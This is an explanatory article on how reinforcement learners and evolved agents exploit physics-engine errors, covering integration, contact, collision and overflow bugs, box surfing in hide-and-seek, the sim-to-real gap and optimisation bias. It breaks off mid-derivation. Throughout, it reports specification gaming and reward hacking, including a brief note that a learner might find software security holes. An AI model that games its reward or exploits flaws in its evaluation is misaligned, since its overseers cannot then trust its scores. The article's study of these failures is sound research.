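# Physics-simulator exploits by reinforcement learners and the sim-to-real gap

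## Training robots in simulation and the gap to reality

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards whatever scores well. Roboticists often run the trials in a simulator, a program that imitates the robot and its surroundings, and then copy the finished controller onto the physical machine, a step called sim-to-real transfer. Every simulator gets some of the physics wrong, so a controller often does worse on the machine than in simulation. Sometimes the controller did well in simulation because of those errors. Behaviour that scores well by relying on an error in the simulated physics is called a simulator exploit. Transfer is still an open problem in general, and *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) describes it as "a central challenge in robot learning".

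### From a reward to a gallop

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained the Minitaur, a four-legged robot about half a metre long with two motors per leg. Such training produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. The Minitaur's policy for running was a small neural network. It took in twelve numbers (the body's tilt in two directions, the speed of each tilt, and the angles of the eight motors) and output a target position for each leg.

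The reward is the score the learner receives at each step. For the Minitaur it was, in words:

reward = distance moved forwards − w × energy the motors spent

The weight w was 0.008. The formula has no term for legs or gaits. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Here, an episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, or about six seconds, and ended early if the body tilted by more than 0.5 radians (roughly 29 degrees). Most definitions also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, with γ a little below one.

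Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Tan and colleagues ran 25 episodes at a time, adjusted the network so that actions which had led to better returns became more likely, and repeated this for up to seven million steps. The Minitaur learned to gallop, although nobody had specified a gallop, because that way of covering ground scored well. On the real robot, the gallop was almost as fast as a gait that experts had tuned by hand (1.18 against 1.21 metres per second) and used 35% less power. This kind of reward is appealing because it leaves the method open, but that also makes exploits possible.

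All seven million steps took place inside a physics engine, the program that computes how simulated bodies move, collide and rub against each other. The engine tracks the position and velocity of every part of the robot. Given the motor commands, it calculates the forces, including those under the feet, and uses them to work out where each part will be one time step later. In the Minitaur's case, a time step is about six milliseconds. The engine doesn't simulate the moments between steps, so a foot can be above the floor at one step and inside it at the next, and the engine then has to handle the overlap.

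### Why the training happens in a computer

Tan and colleagues trained the Minitaur robot in simulation because a real robot can be damaged and is troublesome to reset. Learning to gallop took seven million steps of six milliseconds each, which is nearly twelve hours of running, but the simulated training finished in three and a quarter hours. A real Minitaur would have spent much of those twelve hours falling over, with someone standing by to pick it up.

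The ability to reset a simulator is more useful than it might seem. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a robot hand that must recover when an object starts to slip. Its policy needs to train on many slips, and a simulator can stage one a thousand times. The monograph also notes that engineers can restart from a saved state and replay the same moment with a different friction coefficient to see what changes the outcome. They can read contact forces that the deployed robot cannot sense.

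Simulation also lets engineers train robots at scale. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, ran 4,096 simulated environments at once on a single graphics card. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, also used a single card, and trained a humanoid in a quarter of an hour to walk over rough ground while random shoves disturbed it. Fast training matters because engineers usually have to repeat it. In the routine Seo and colleagues describe, engineers train a policy, put it on the robot, discover something the simulator lacked, correct the simulator, and train again from the start until the policy is reliable.

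### What a physics engine leaves out

Physics engines get much of their speed from simplifying the physics. In *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning*, Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues rate the accuracy of MuJoCo, a popular research engine, as high. They rate its variant for graphics cards, which is suited to running thousands of copies, as medium. They also complain that current models of contact, which walking depends on, often oversimplify or relax basic physical principles.

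*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest list of what simulators leave out. Most engines treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, whereas real links bend and vibrate under load and real joints have some play. Contact is even harder to simulate, because materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a foot can stick, slip and lift off within a moment. To save computation, engines replace all this with a few contact points, a simplified friction law, or imaginary springs that push overlapping bodies apart. The time step is also a compromise, since a shorter one generally gives a more accurate result but takes more computation.

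Motors cause at least as much trouble. A typical simulated motor instantly delivers exactly the torque the policy commands. A real motor lags, has dead zones near zero, and runs through the manufacturer's control software, which the roboticist often cannot inspect. Its torque also depends on battery voltage, which drops when the robot accelerates hard. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries, because a battery's behaviour depends on load, temperature and age.

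Delay is an easily overlooked difference between simulation and reality. In Bullet, the physics engine that Tan and colleagues used, commands took effect immediately and sensor readings were current. On the physical Minitaur, the main controller received information that was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds old, or about three time steps. A robot that corrects its balance using old readings can overcorrect in one direction and then the other until it falls over.

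### The reality gap and the performance gap

People use "the sim-to-real gap" for two different things, and Aljalbout and colleagues separate them. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. Its main parts concern dynamics (what happens next) and perception (what the sensors report). For the dynamics part, they take situations and actions from the real environment, compare the simulator's prediction of the next state with what really follows, and average the discrepancy:

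G_dyn = average over real (s, a) of D( T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a) )

Here, s is the state, a is the action, T is the rule that gives the probabilities of the next state, and D is any measure of how much two such predictions differ.

The performance gap belongs to a particular policy. It is the difference between that policy's expected return in simulation and its expected return in reality:

G_perf = | J_sim(policy) − J_real(policy) |

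Tan and colleagues measured expected return, J, both in simulation and on the robot. For each version of their simulator, they trained 100 controllers, took the three with the highest simulated returns, and ran each of them three times on the robot. With the original simulator, the top controllers scored well in simulation but badly on the robot. After the team added realistic motors and delays to the simulator, the two scores were close.

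Either of the two gaps can be small while the other is large. A simulator need not be perfect for a policy to transfer, provided the policy tolerates the differences. More troublingly, a simulator can look accurate and still be a bad place to train. G_dyn averages over situations that occur in reality, but a learner can reach situations that never do, where nobody has checked the simulator's predictions. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports that neural-network simulators that were accurate on held-out recordings proved useless for training policies.

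A small G_perf is useful only if the return on the real robot is also high. Under the Minitaur's reward, a robot that stands still earns nothing in simulation or in reality, so its performance gap is zero. G_perf is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. The Minitaur trotted at about 0.50 metres per second in simulation and 0.60 in reality, so the simulator underestimated its speed. An exploit produces the opposite error because it inflates the simulated score.

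Published top speeds for running robots are also mostly higher in simulation than in reality. Tao and colleagues list three earlier four-legged systems that reached 5.7, 6.7 and 6.5 metres per second in simulation, and 3.9, 4.1 and 5.9 outdoors. Their own robot reached 12.4 in simulation and 11.65 outdoors. The comparison is rough because the teams used different test procedures, but two of the four robots had a substantial shortfall of more than 30%.

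### Three ways to fail

The cause of a performance gap can't be identified from the gap alone, and one kind of failure produces no gap. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts the best-known example, a set of virtual creatures that the computer artist Karl Sims bred in 1994. Sims used simulated evolution rather than reinforcement learning. A program generated creatures out of blocks, scored each one, and bred the next generation from the highest scorers. The score for locomotion was average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like wriggling, but he got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel further.

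The physics was correct, since a real tower also picks up speed when it topples and would have scored just as high. The fault was a misspecified reward, one that favours something other than the intended task even when the physics is right. Sims therefore let each creature settle before the measurement began, and left the physics unchanged. Such fixes do not always work. When a later researcher, Krcah, bred creatures for jumping and scored the height of their centre of gravity, he sometimes got motionless towers. He switched to scoring the height of whichever block had started lowest, and got long poles that fell head first and swung their feet into the air.

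A simulator exploit differs from Sims's towers because its score depends on the physics being wrong. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk, but a simulator bug let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead. Fixing the bug would eliminate the reward for sliding, while Sims's towers would still be rewarded under correct physics.

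A policy can also fail on the real robot because of a simulator error that gave the learner no advantage, which is a plain mismatch rather than an exploit. Tan and colleagues' first simulator had neither a realistic motor model nor any delay. Training in it produced only a slow walk, and the real Minitaur fell at once. If anything, the errors had held the policy back. Mismatch tends to be worse on cheaper hardware. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) measured a delay of more than 50 milliseconds on the Mini Pupper 2, a low-cost four-legged robot, around three times the Minitaur's. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* distinguishes exploitation from mismatch by describing it as learning that finds where the simulator is wrong "in the policy's favour".

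In practice, exploitation can be hard to distinguish from a mismatch between simulator and robot. Real motors cannot deliver unlimited torque, and a simulator that omits the limit may cause either problem. Tan and colleagues found a mismatch. One of their motor models assumed that torque rises in proportion to current, which stops being true at high currents, and controllers that worked in simulation left the real robot sinking down or unable to lift its feet. Tao and colleagues worked at far higher speeds, where motors can deliver less torque. When they trained a policy without that limit, it came to rely on torque the hardware could not supply. In a second simulator with realistic limits, it reached 11.0 metres per second, against 12.4 for the policy trained with the limit, and its body rocked more. They reasonably call this exploitation, because the missing limit gave the policy extra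 power for sprinting, whereas the omission in Tan and colleagues' model only made the simulation of a slower robot inaccurate.

The border between exploits and misspecified rewards is also unclear. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that placed every atom at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. The flaw was in the physics, but they classify the case as a misspecified goal because the energy model was also the score. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so for them the sliding robot had a misspecified task. *Physical AI* instead lists the test for success among the places where a simulation can differ from reality. These sources disagree more about classification than about facts. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to repair, since rewriting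 the reward will not fix a faulty contact model and perfect physics would not have stopped Sims's towers from falling over.

Simulator exploits matter beyond robotics because they complicate an argument about advanced AI. Some people hold that reality reliably corrects an AI's capabilities, since mistaken ideas about how the world works lead to visible failure, while nothing comparable corrects its values. But a simulator's score is capability feedback, a signal meant to make a learner better at a task rather than to shape its values, and when a learner exploits the simulator, that signal is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that the problem is limited to simulators. For example, the designer of a traffic-routing system might assume that the road network's software has no security holes, and a capable enough learner might find one. Defenders of the argument can reply that the real robot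 eventually falls over and its engineers can see that it has. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how exploits arise, how often people catch them, and what it takes to fix them.

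## How learners exploit errors in physics engines

The recorded simulator exploits come from a few kinds of error. Engines make mistakes when they advance motion from one time step to the next, push overlapping bodies apart, detect collisions or store very large numbers. Some simulated worlds also allow movements that real physics forbids. In most of the cases below, the learner gained energy or speed that a real machine could not have gained in the same way.

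Many of the best accounts of these exploits involve simulated evolution, the method behind Karl Sims's falling towers, rather than reinforcement learning. Evolution can often change the body as well as the controller, whereas reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy for a fixed body. But both use only a score to evaluate behaviour. If a numerical error makes a creature swim faster, its score rises just as it would for a better stroke, and either method will then produce more of that behaviour.

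Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes from machine learning, that reinforcement learning and evolutionary search routinely find similar exploits. They compare a simulated humanoid with an earlier six-legged robot. The humanoid, trained with a form of reinforcement learning that looks for varied gaits, dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. The six-legged robot, produced by evolutionary search, flipped onto its back and also travelled without using its feet. Neither trick obviously needed faulty physics, so the comparison is evidence about search in general. The contact errors described below are better evidence about physics engines, because similar ones appeared with both methods.

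### Errors that grow with fast motion

Explicit Euler integration is the simplest way to calculate where a body part will be one time step later. This method treats the speed and force at the start of the step as constant throughout it.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate during faster motion. When Sims bred creatures for swimming, some twitched small body parts very quickly and swam at unrealistic speeds.

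A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the extra energy comes from. The weight should swing back and forth forever with constant energy. Call its position x, its velocity v, its angular frequency ω and the time step h. Explicit Euler updates it like this:

new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·ω²·x

The energy per kilogram is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². Putting the new values into that formula, the terms containing x·v cancel, which leaves:

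new E = E × (1 + (ωh)²)

The factor is always greater than one, so the weight gains energy at every step. As the weight moves outwards, the spring's pull should strengthen during each step, but the engine uses the weaker pull from the start of the step, so the weight slows down too little. On the way back in, the pull from the start of the step is too strong, so the weight speeds up too much.

With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a weight on a frictionless spring at ω = 10 radians per second (about 1.6 swings a second) gains 1% more energy per step. After a second, or 100 steps, its energy has grown about 2.7-fold. At ω = 2, or roughly one swing every three seconds, it gains only about 4% a second. The gain per step grows with the square of the frequency, so moving five times as fast brings 25 times the gain. This is why a swimmer can gain energy by twitching, and why someone watching slow swimmers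 might notice nothing wrong. Simulated water also drains energy from a swimmer, so it comes out ahead only if it moves fast enough for the gain to exceed the drain.

Shortening the time step reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. At 0.001 seconds, the faster weight still gains about 10% more energy each second, and the simulation takes ten times as much computation. A better integration method helps far more. Sims's finished system used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces several times within each step. For the same weight at the original time step, this kind of method cuts the energy error from 1% per step to less than one part in ten million. A small change to Euler's method also removes the steady growth. If the engine updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, the energy fluctuates but stays bounded, as long as ωh is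 below two.

Time steps caused trouble for later researchers too. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 with MathEngine, a commercial physics engine, and a time step of 0.05 seconds. They limited the forces at the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at that step size. Numerical errors accumulated until the creature "exploded", with its parts flying off in random directions. Because the score rewarded movement, they could not safely leave such creatures in the population. They counted the engine's warnings, checked for abnormal speeds, and stopped evaluating any creature that exceeded the limits. Other engines they tried, including Havok, had their own weaknesses, and they concluded that evolutionary search would almost inevitably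 encounter them.

### Overlaps and the force that removes them

Contact is another source of free energy. When a foot ends a time step inside the floor, the engine has to push it out, often by treating the overlap as a compressed spring.

Suppose that the spring has a stiffness k of 100,000 newtons per metre, the foot is moving down at 2 metres per second, and the time step is 0.01 seconds. A foot that starts the step just above the floor can finish it 2 centimetres below. Nothing slowed it on the way in, because there was no contact when the step began. The spring nevertheless now holds as much energy as if something had pressed it down by 2 centimetres:

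½ × k × (v × h)² = ½ × 100,000 × 0.02² = 20 joules

On a real floor, the energy of compression would have come from the foot's motion. Here the simulator creates it, and it is enough to lift a one-kilogram weight about two metres. With a time step of 0.001 seconds, a tenth as long, the foot can sink only 2 millimetres and the added energy is at most 0.2 joules, a hundredth as much. How much of the stored energy the body carries away depends on its mass, any damping in the contact, and how the engine calculates the exit.

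In an experiment by Nick Cheney and colleagues, which Lehman and colleagues recount, simulated soft robots evolved in a way that lengthened the simulator's time step. The robots were made of cells. To save computation, the simulator estimated how short each robot's time step needed to be, treating robots with many cells as less stable and giving them shorter steps. Over generations, the robots shrank to a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps without the engine detecting a collision, and the corrective force pushed them back out, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

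Cheney's team fixed the simulator by increasing the damping on ground contact, which absorbs some of the energy as the body comes back out of the ground. They also raised the minimum size of a creature and changed how the time step was calculated, so that small bodies were no longer simulated so coarsely. The exploit depended on evolution being able to redesign the body, so a reinforcement learner controlling a fixed robot could not have removed cells to get a longer time step.

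*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot with 3D-printed parts and an accompanying simulation in MuJoCo. In the team's early experiments, policies earned high rewards in simulation by flipping the motor commands between extremes, which made the feet jitter rapidly. The jitter moved the simulated robot forwards, but the real robot could not reproduce the effect.

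Lupu and colleagues stopped the robot from sliding by changing two MuJoCo settings, *solref* and *solimp*, which control how soft and how heavily damped the contacts are. To check for sliding, they sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and watched for any drift along the ground. They also added a lag of 0.12 seconds to the simulated motors because their controller reacted too aggressively to small errors. They later ran ten policies trained in simulation, with a wide spread of scores, on the real robot without further training, and all ten made it walk in the right direction. The test with rapid commands is worth copying because it checks the simulator in the sort of motion that a learner might produce and an engineer would be unlikely to try.

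### Collisions that the engine gets wrong

The extra energy in the previous cases came from approximations that work well enough when motion is slow and time steps are short. Learners can also exploit bugs. When Sims bred creatures for jumping, some evolved to strike themselves, because an error in the collision-handling code threw a creature into the air if the corners of two of its body parts touched in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues compare the results to impossibly strong grasshoppers. After Sims corrected the code, the creatures evolved movements that obeyed the simulated laws of physics.

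A little-known bug in the Torque game engine also affected NERO, a video game released in 2005 in which players train a squad of robots that evolve during play. Players were supposed to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go round them, but during development the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls and over the top. The robots went round the walls once the developers had closed the loophole.

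Bugs of this kind persist in current engines. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigates one in PhysX, an engine that several popular robotics benchmarks use. In one test, a policy places a can in a basket and lets go. The can is sitting correctly inside, but PhysX reports that it is embedded in the basket's wall. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. It flies out, and the benchmark records a failure.

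Zhou and colleagues traced the false reports of overlap to a fixed threshold in the collision detection. PhysX leaves very small triangles out of its distance calculation because it treats them as degenerate, and the pieces of a thin basket wall can fall below the limit. On this task, the engine reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres, but in the episodes the team traced in detail, the surfaces were a median of 15 millimetres apart. PhysX then tries to remove the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second for an overlap of 21.5 millimetres.

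MuJoCo corrects overlaps more gently, by spreading each correction over several steps. To compare the engines, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in its basket in 300 resting positions, with no robot present. PhysX, at the benchmark's settings, threw the can out in 91% of them, and MuJoCo, at its default settings, in 5%. MuJoCo's figure rose to 42% when the team made it correct overlaps faster, so the difference depends partly on the settings. Replacing the threshold in PhysX with the much smaller one from a later version fixed the problem. One policy, LingBot-VA, then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, and none of the 100 contained a false ejection.

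In the terms of the previous section, this error is a mismatch and not an exploit, because it mostly reduced the policies' success. It also affected the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations. Of 22 that failed on the basket task, 16 contained an ejection, and a fixed script cannot have learned to provoke one. But whether a bug helps or harms a learner depends on the reward. A learner rewarded for throwing objects a long way could presumably use this bug to score very well.

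Learners also exploit simulator errors in manipulation tasks. *ConCent* (2026), a method for teaching contact-heavy tasks from a single real demonstration, notes that reinforcement learning in simulation often exploits unrealistic contacts and produces policies that fail on real hardware. The method first adjusts the shape of the simulated object's contact surfaces until the simulator reproduces the demonstration. It then restricts the policy to the same sequence of contacts, so the simulator can remain wrong elsewhere. Lupu and colleagues, by contrast, corrected the contact model and did not restrict the policy.

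### Numbers too large to store

A computer gives each number a fixed amount of memory. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, and adding one more resets it to zero. In 1997, Robert Feldt ran into this kind of error while evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how hard to press on the drums. The score rewarded smooth stops that put little stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot.

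Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but evolution almost immediately produced near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary program, so he checked the simulator. The successful controllers were applying so much force to the hook that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero, which meant zero stress and a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same commands would have been disastrous. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the repair, but they say the episode helped inspire the use of evolutionary search to find software bugs.

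Reinforcement learning has also caused MuJoCo, a standard research simulator, to overflow. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a program could choose a learning algorithm's settings better than human experts. One task was HalfCheetah, a running animal simulated in MuJoCo whose reward is its forward speed. The agents planned with neural networks trained to predict the physics, but their scores came from MuJoCo itself, so the limits they reached were those of MuJoCo and the HalfCheetah task.

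Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled continuously instead of running, which let them reach far higher speeds. In the best case, the top five agents averaged a return of around 50,000, which Zhang and colleagues put at about ten times the return from settings an expert had tuned by hand. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so if the reward counts metres per second, that return corresponds to an average speed of about 180 kilometres an hour. Some agents went so fast that the simulator crashed with an overflow error. The team attributes this to a bug in the HalfCheetah environment that allows the forward speed to grow without limit. They don't report fixing the bug, and they stopped plotting a group's results once a third of its agents had crashed the simulation.

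Feldt's controllers got their perfect scores from overflow, while the cheetahs got their reward from speed and overflow ended the run. The cheetahs cartwheeled partly because the reward measured speed rather than running. A real jointed body could cartwheel too, so only the unlimited speed depended on errors in the physics.

One of the tuning methods did not lead to the cartwheel. It returned agents to an earlier saved state whenever their performance dropped sharply. This reliably produced fast runners, but a cheetah has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and the method kept replacing agents that stumbled or fell.

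### Worlds that allow too much

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is probably the best-known example of reinforcement learners exploiting errors in a physics engine. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed two teams in a MuJoCo arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers could not move and neither team received rewards, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they received no reward for doing so.

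Each team developed new strategies in response to the other's. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters, and 10 million episodes later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last new strategy. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned what the researchers called box surfing, in which they brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp to get onto the box, and rode the box across the floor to the hiders' shelter.

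Agents could surf on boxes because their movement command applied a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box while gripping it could therefore push itself forwards and carry the box along. On a real floor, a person standing on a box cannot drag it along by tugging at it, because they need something outside the box to push against. MuJoCo calculated the motion from the forces it was given, and the mistake was to allow a force on the agent with no opposite force on another object.

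Baker and colleagues counted surfing as the fifth of their six stages and didn't fix the exploit. The hiders learned to counter it by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

Other exploits in the same arena did depend on errors in simulated contact. Dharna and colleagues quote the team's description of hiders pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers permanently lost access to it. Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site, reported that the seekers found they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

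The hiders also exploited a missing boundary. In early versions the ground was endless, so they could use their head start to grab something to hide behind and keep running. The team added walls and a penalty of −10 for straying too far outside an 18-metre square, compared with the usual reward of +1 or −1 per step. The running itself was physically possible. Dharna and colleagues say the exploit could easily have been classed as a faulty reward, but they list it as an environment flaw because the team changed both the environment and the reward.

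### How much the anecdotes can show

Most of this evidence is anecdotes that researchers chose to report. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26, most of them new first-hand accounts. Collections like these show that exploits occur in several engines and under both kinds of search, but not how often, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing strange happened.

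It isn't clear whether the record overstates or understates how common exploits are. People who collect anecdotes prefer surprising ones, which could make exploits look more common than they are. But researchers who find a bug usually fix it and move on. Lupu and colleagues describe their jittering robot in a few lines about an otherwise unreported experiment, mainly to explain their contact settings. Other teams may well have made similar repairs without writing them down.

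Reinforcement learning also has fewer well-documented cases than the number of stories suggests. Sims, Cheney, Feldt and the NERO developers all used evolutionary search. The three detailed reinforcement learning cases here, hide-and-seek, HalfCheetah and the Open Ant, all ran in MuJoCo. Hide-and-seek and HalfCheetah were simulation-only experiments, so the behaviour was never tested on a physical robot. Of the three, only the Open Ant shows the failure that worries roboticists, in which a policy scores well by exploiting an error in the simulated physics and the real robot then cannot reproduce the behaviour.

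Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate, though they counted engine errors, not exploits. They found the false ejections concentrated in five tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers. On those tasks, 59 of LingBot-VA's 260 episodes (about 23%) contained one. Nineteen of the 59 still counted as successes, in some cases perhaps because the can flew up and landed back in the basket. In the benchmark's other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures involved such an error. Because the errors are so unevenly spread, an engine's average rate would be a poor estimate of the risk in any particular task.

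Researchers could count some exploits directly but seldom do. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, examines how the field handles penetration, the overlap between a simulated hand and the object it is holding. One system in the review reports success in 94.6% of grasps and openly excludes penetration from its measurements. Only one method, TopoRetarget, reports penetration as a result in its own right, including the share of frames in which the overlap exceeds 2 millimetres. But those measurements cover only the reference motions that the policy is supposed to imitate, not the motions it produces after training. A simulated hand that held an object by sinking its fingers into the object could pass such an evaluation.

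## Why more optimisation finds more simulator errors

A simulator error can raise a policy's score just as good technique can. Training favours errors partly because it compares a huge number of policies by an imperfect score, and the top scores tend to belong to policies whose scores are too high. Training also changes the policies it compares, which can inflate those scores further.

### Picking the best of many

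Suppose an engineer has ten candidate gaits for a walking robot, and each would score exactly 1.0 on the real machine. The simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The engineer keeps the gait with the highest simulated score, which will be about 1.31 on average. For the best of 100 such gaits, the average rises to about 1.50, and for the best of 1,000, to about 1.65. The longer searches don't improve real performance, because every gait still scores 1.0 on the real robot.

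Choosing the gait with the highest score introduces an upward bias, even though the individual scores are unbiased, because a gait is more likely to be chosen if an error inflates its score. Rerunning that gait in the same simulator doesn't help if the error comes from the simulated physics, because the score will be inflated by the same amount.

Decision analysts, who compare options such as investment projects by their estimated value, call this the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

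Equally good options are an extreme case. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, report that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Choosing the top score can still be sensible. If the gaits' true worth also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around 1.0, the best-scoring of 1,000 gaits will have a simulated score of about 1.92 and a true worth of about 1.46. The score is much too high, but the gait is still much better than average. Random error therefore explains inflated scores better than it explains policies that fail outright.

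Roboticists often make this kind of choice. Tan and colleagues picked the top three of 100 Minitaur controllers by simulated return. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) describes a similar choice within a single training run. Khor and Weng trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, for 20,000 iterations. The average reward peaked at around iteration 3,000, dipped, recovered, and then fluctuated within a limited range. Any policy saved during that long final stretch was a candidate for the real robot. Engineers usually try several high-scoring policies on the robot and keep one that works, according to Khor and Weng, who call this cherry-picking. They propose instead ranking the candidates by the lowest average reward each could get if the real mix of situations differed from the simulated mix by up to a set amount.

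### Simulation optimisation bias

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) describes the problem in general terms as simulation optimisation bias, the overestimate of performance that comes from choosing the policy that scores best in an imperfect simulator. The paper treats a simulator's uncertain parameters, such as masses, friction and delays, as random draws. Each draw gives a slightly different simulator, and a policy's average return over all possible draws is used as the measure of its true performance. An engineer can train on only a sample of these simulators, and often on just one.

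They show that the best score in the sample is, on average, at least as high as the best true average score. For example, suppose the floor is equally likely to be grippy or slippery. Gait A scores 1.4 on the grippy floor and 0.6 on the slippery one, and gait B does the reverse, so each averages 1.0. Whichever floor the engineer simulates, one of the gaits scores 1.4, and training finds it. The bias is the difference between that score and the true average of 1.0, which is 0.4.

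In symbols, let J(θ, ξ) be the return of policy θ in simulator ξ, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average return over n randomly drawn simulators. Then:

bias = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

To see why the bias can't be negative, fix any one policy θ. Whatever simulators the engineer happens to draw, the highest score in the sample is at least as high as the score of θ:

max over all policies of Ĵₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(θ)

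Averaging both sides over all possible draws turns the right-hand side into the true worth of θ, because the sampled score of θ is correct on average. Since θ could be any policy, the expected maximum is at least the highest true worth. The two are equal only if a truly best policy also has the highest sampled score in practically every draw.

The engineer's disappointment can be larger than this bias, because the formula compares the winning score with the value of the truly best policy, and the winner may be a worse policy.

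The bias shrinks as the engineer samples more simulators. With two simulated floors, half the time there is one of each kind, and both gaits average 1.0. The other half, both floors are the same kind, and one gait averages 1.4. The expected best score is therefore 1.2, which halves the bias to 0.2. With 100 floors, the bias is about 0.03, because the floors usually split almost evenly between the two kinds.

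Muratore and colleagues prove that adding a simulator never increases the expected bias. Leaving out each of n + 1 simulators in turn gives n + 1 groups of n. A policy's average score over all the simulators equals the mean of its average scores in these groups. Choosing the best policy separately for each group gives a mean score at least as high as any single policy's mean across the groups. So the expected best score with n + 1 simulators can't exceed that with n. This is one argument for training a policy across many simulators. In the example with 1,000 equally good gaits, averaging each gait's score over 100 simulators with independent errors would lower the expected top score from 1.65 to about 1.06.

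One example of the effect is a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who wants to be thrown as low as possible but must set the spring without knowing which planet it is. Even when the setting was optimised over 30 randomly drawn planets, the predicted result was too optimistic by about 0.9 metres.

Averaging only removes errors that vary from one simulator to the next. If every simulator has the same faulty contact model, varying the friction coefficient won't fix it. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the real world lies within the range of simulators they sample, which nobody can guarantee for a physical robot. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, also warn that the problem gets worse when the model leaves out physical phenomena.

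The 2019 study also included two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Optimisation bias may have contributed, but the trials don't isolate its effect. The team also suspected a wrong friction value for the first machine and a worn plastic gear in the second, and either could cause a mismatch between simulator and machine even without optimisation bias.

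### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, is a more reassuring theoretical result. It limits how much a policy's return can differ between two environments with nearly the same physics.

Suppose that in every situation, and for every action, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most δ in total variation. Total variation is the share of the probability that one would have to move to turn one set of predictions into the other. Start the same policy from the same state in both worlds. At each step, the two runs separate with a probability of at most δ, so after t steps they have separated with a probability of at most tδ. If rewards lie between 0 and R, separated runs can differ by at most R per step. Discounting each step by γᵗ and adding up gives:

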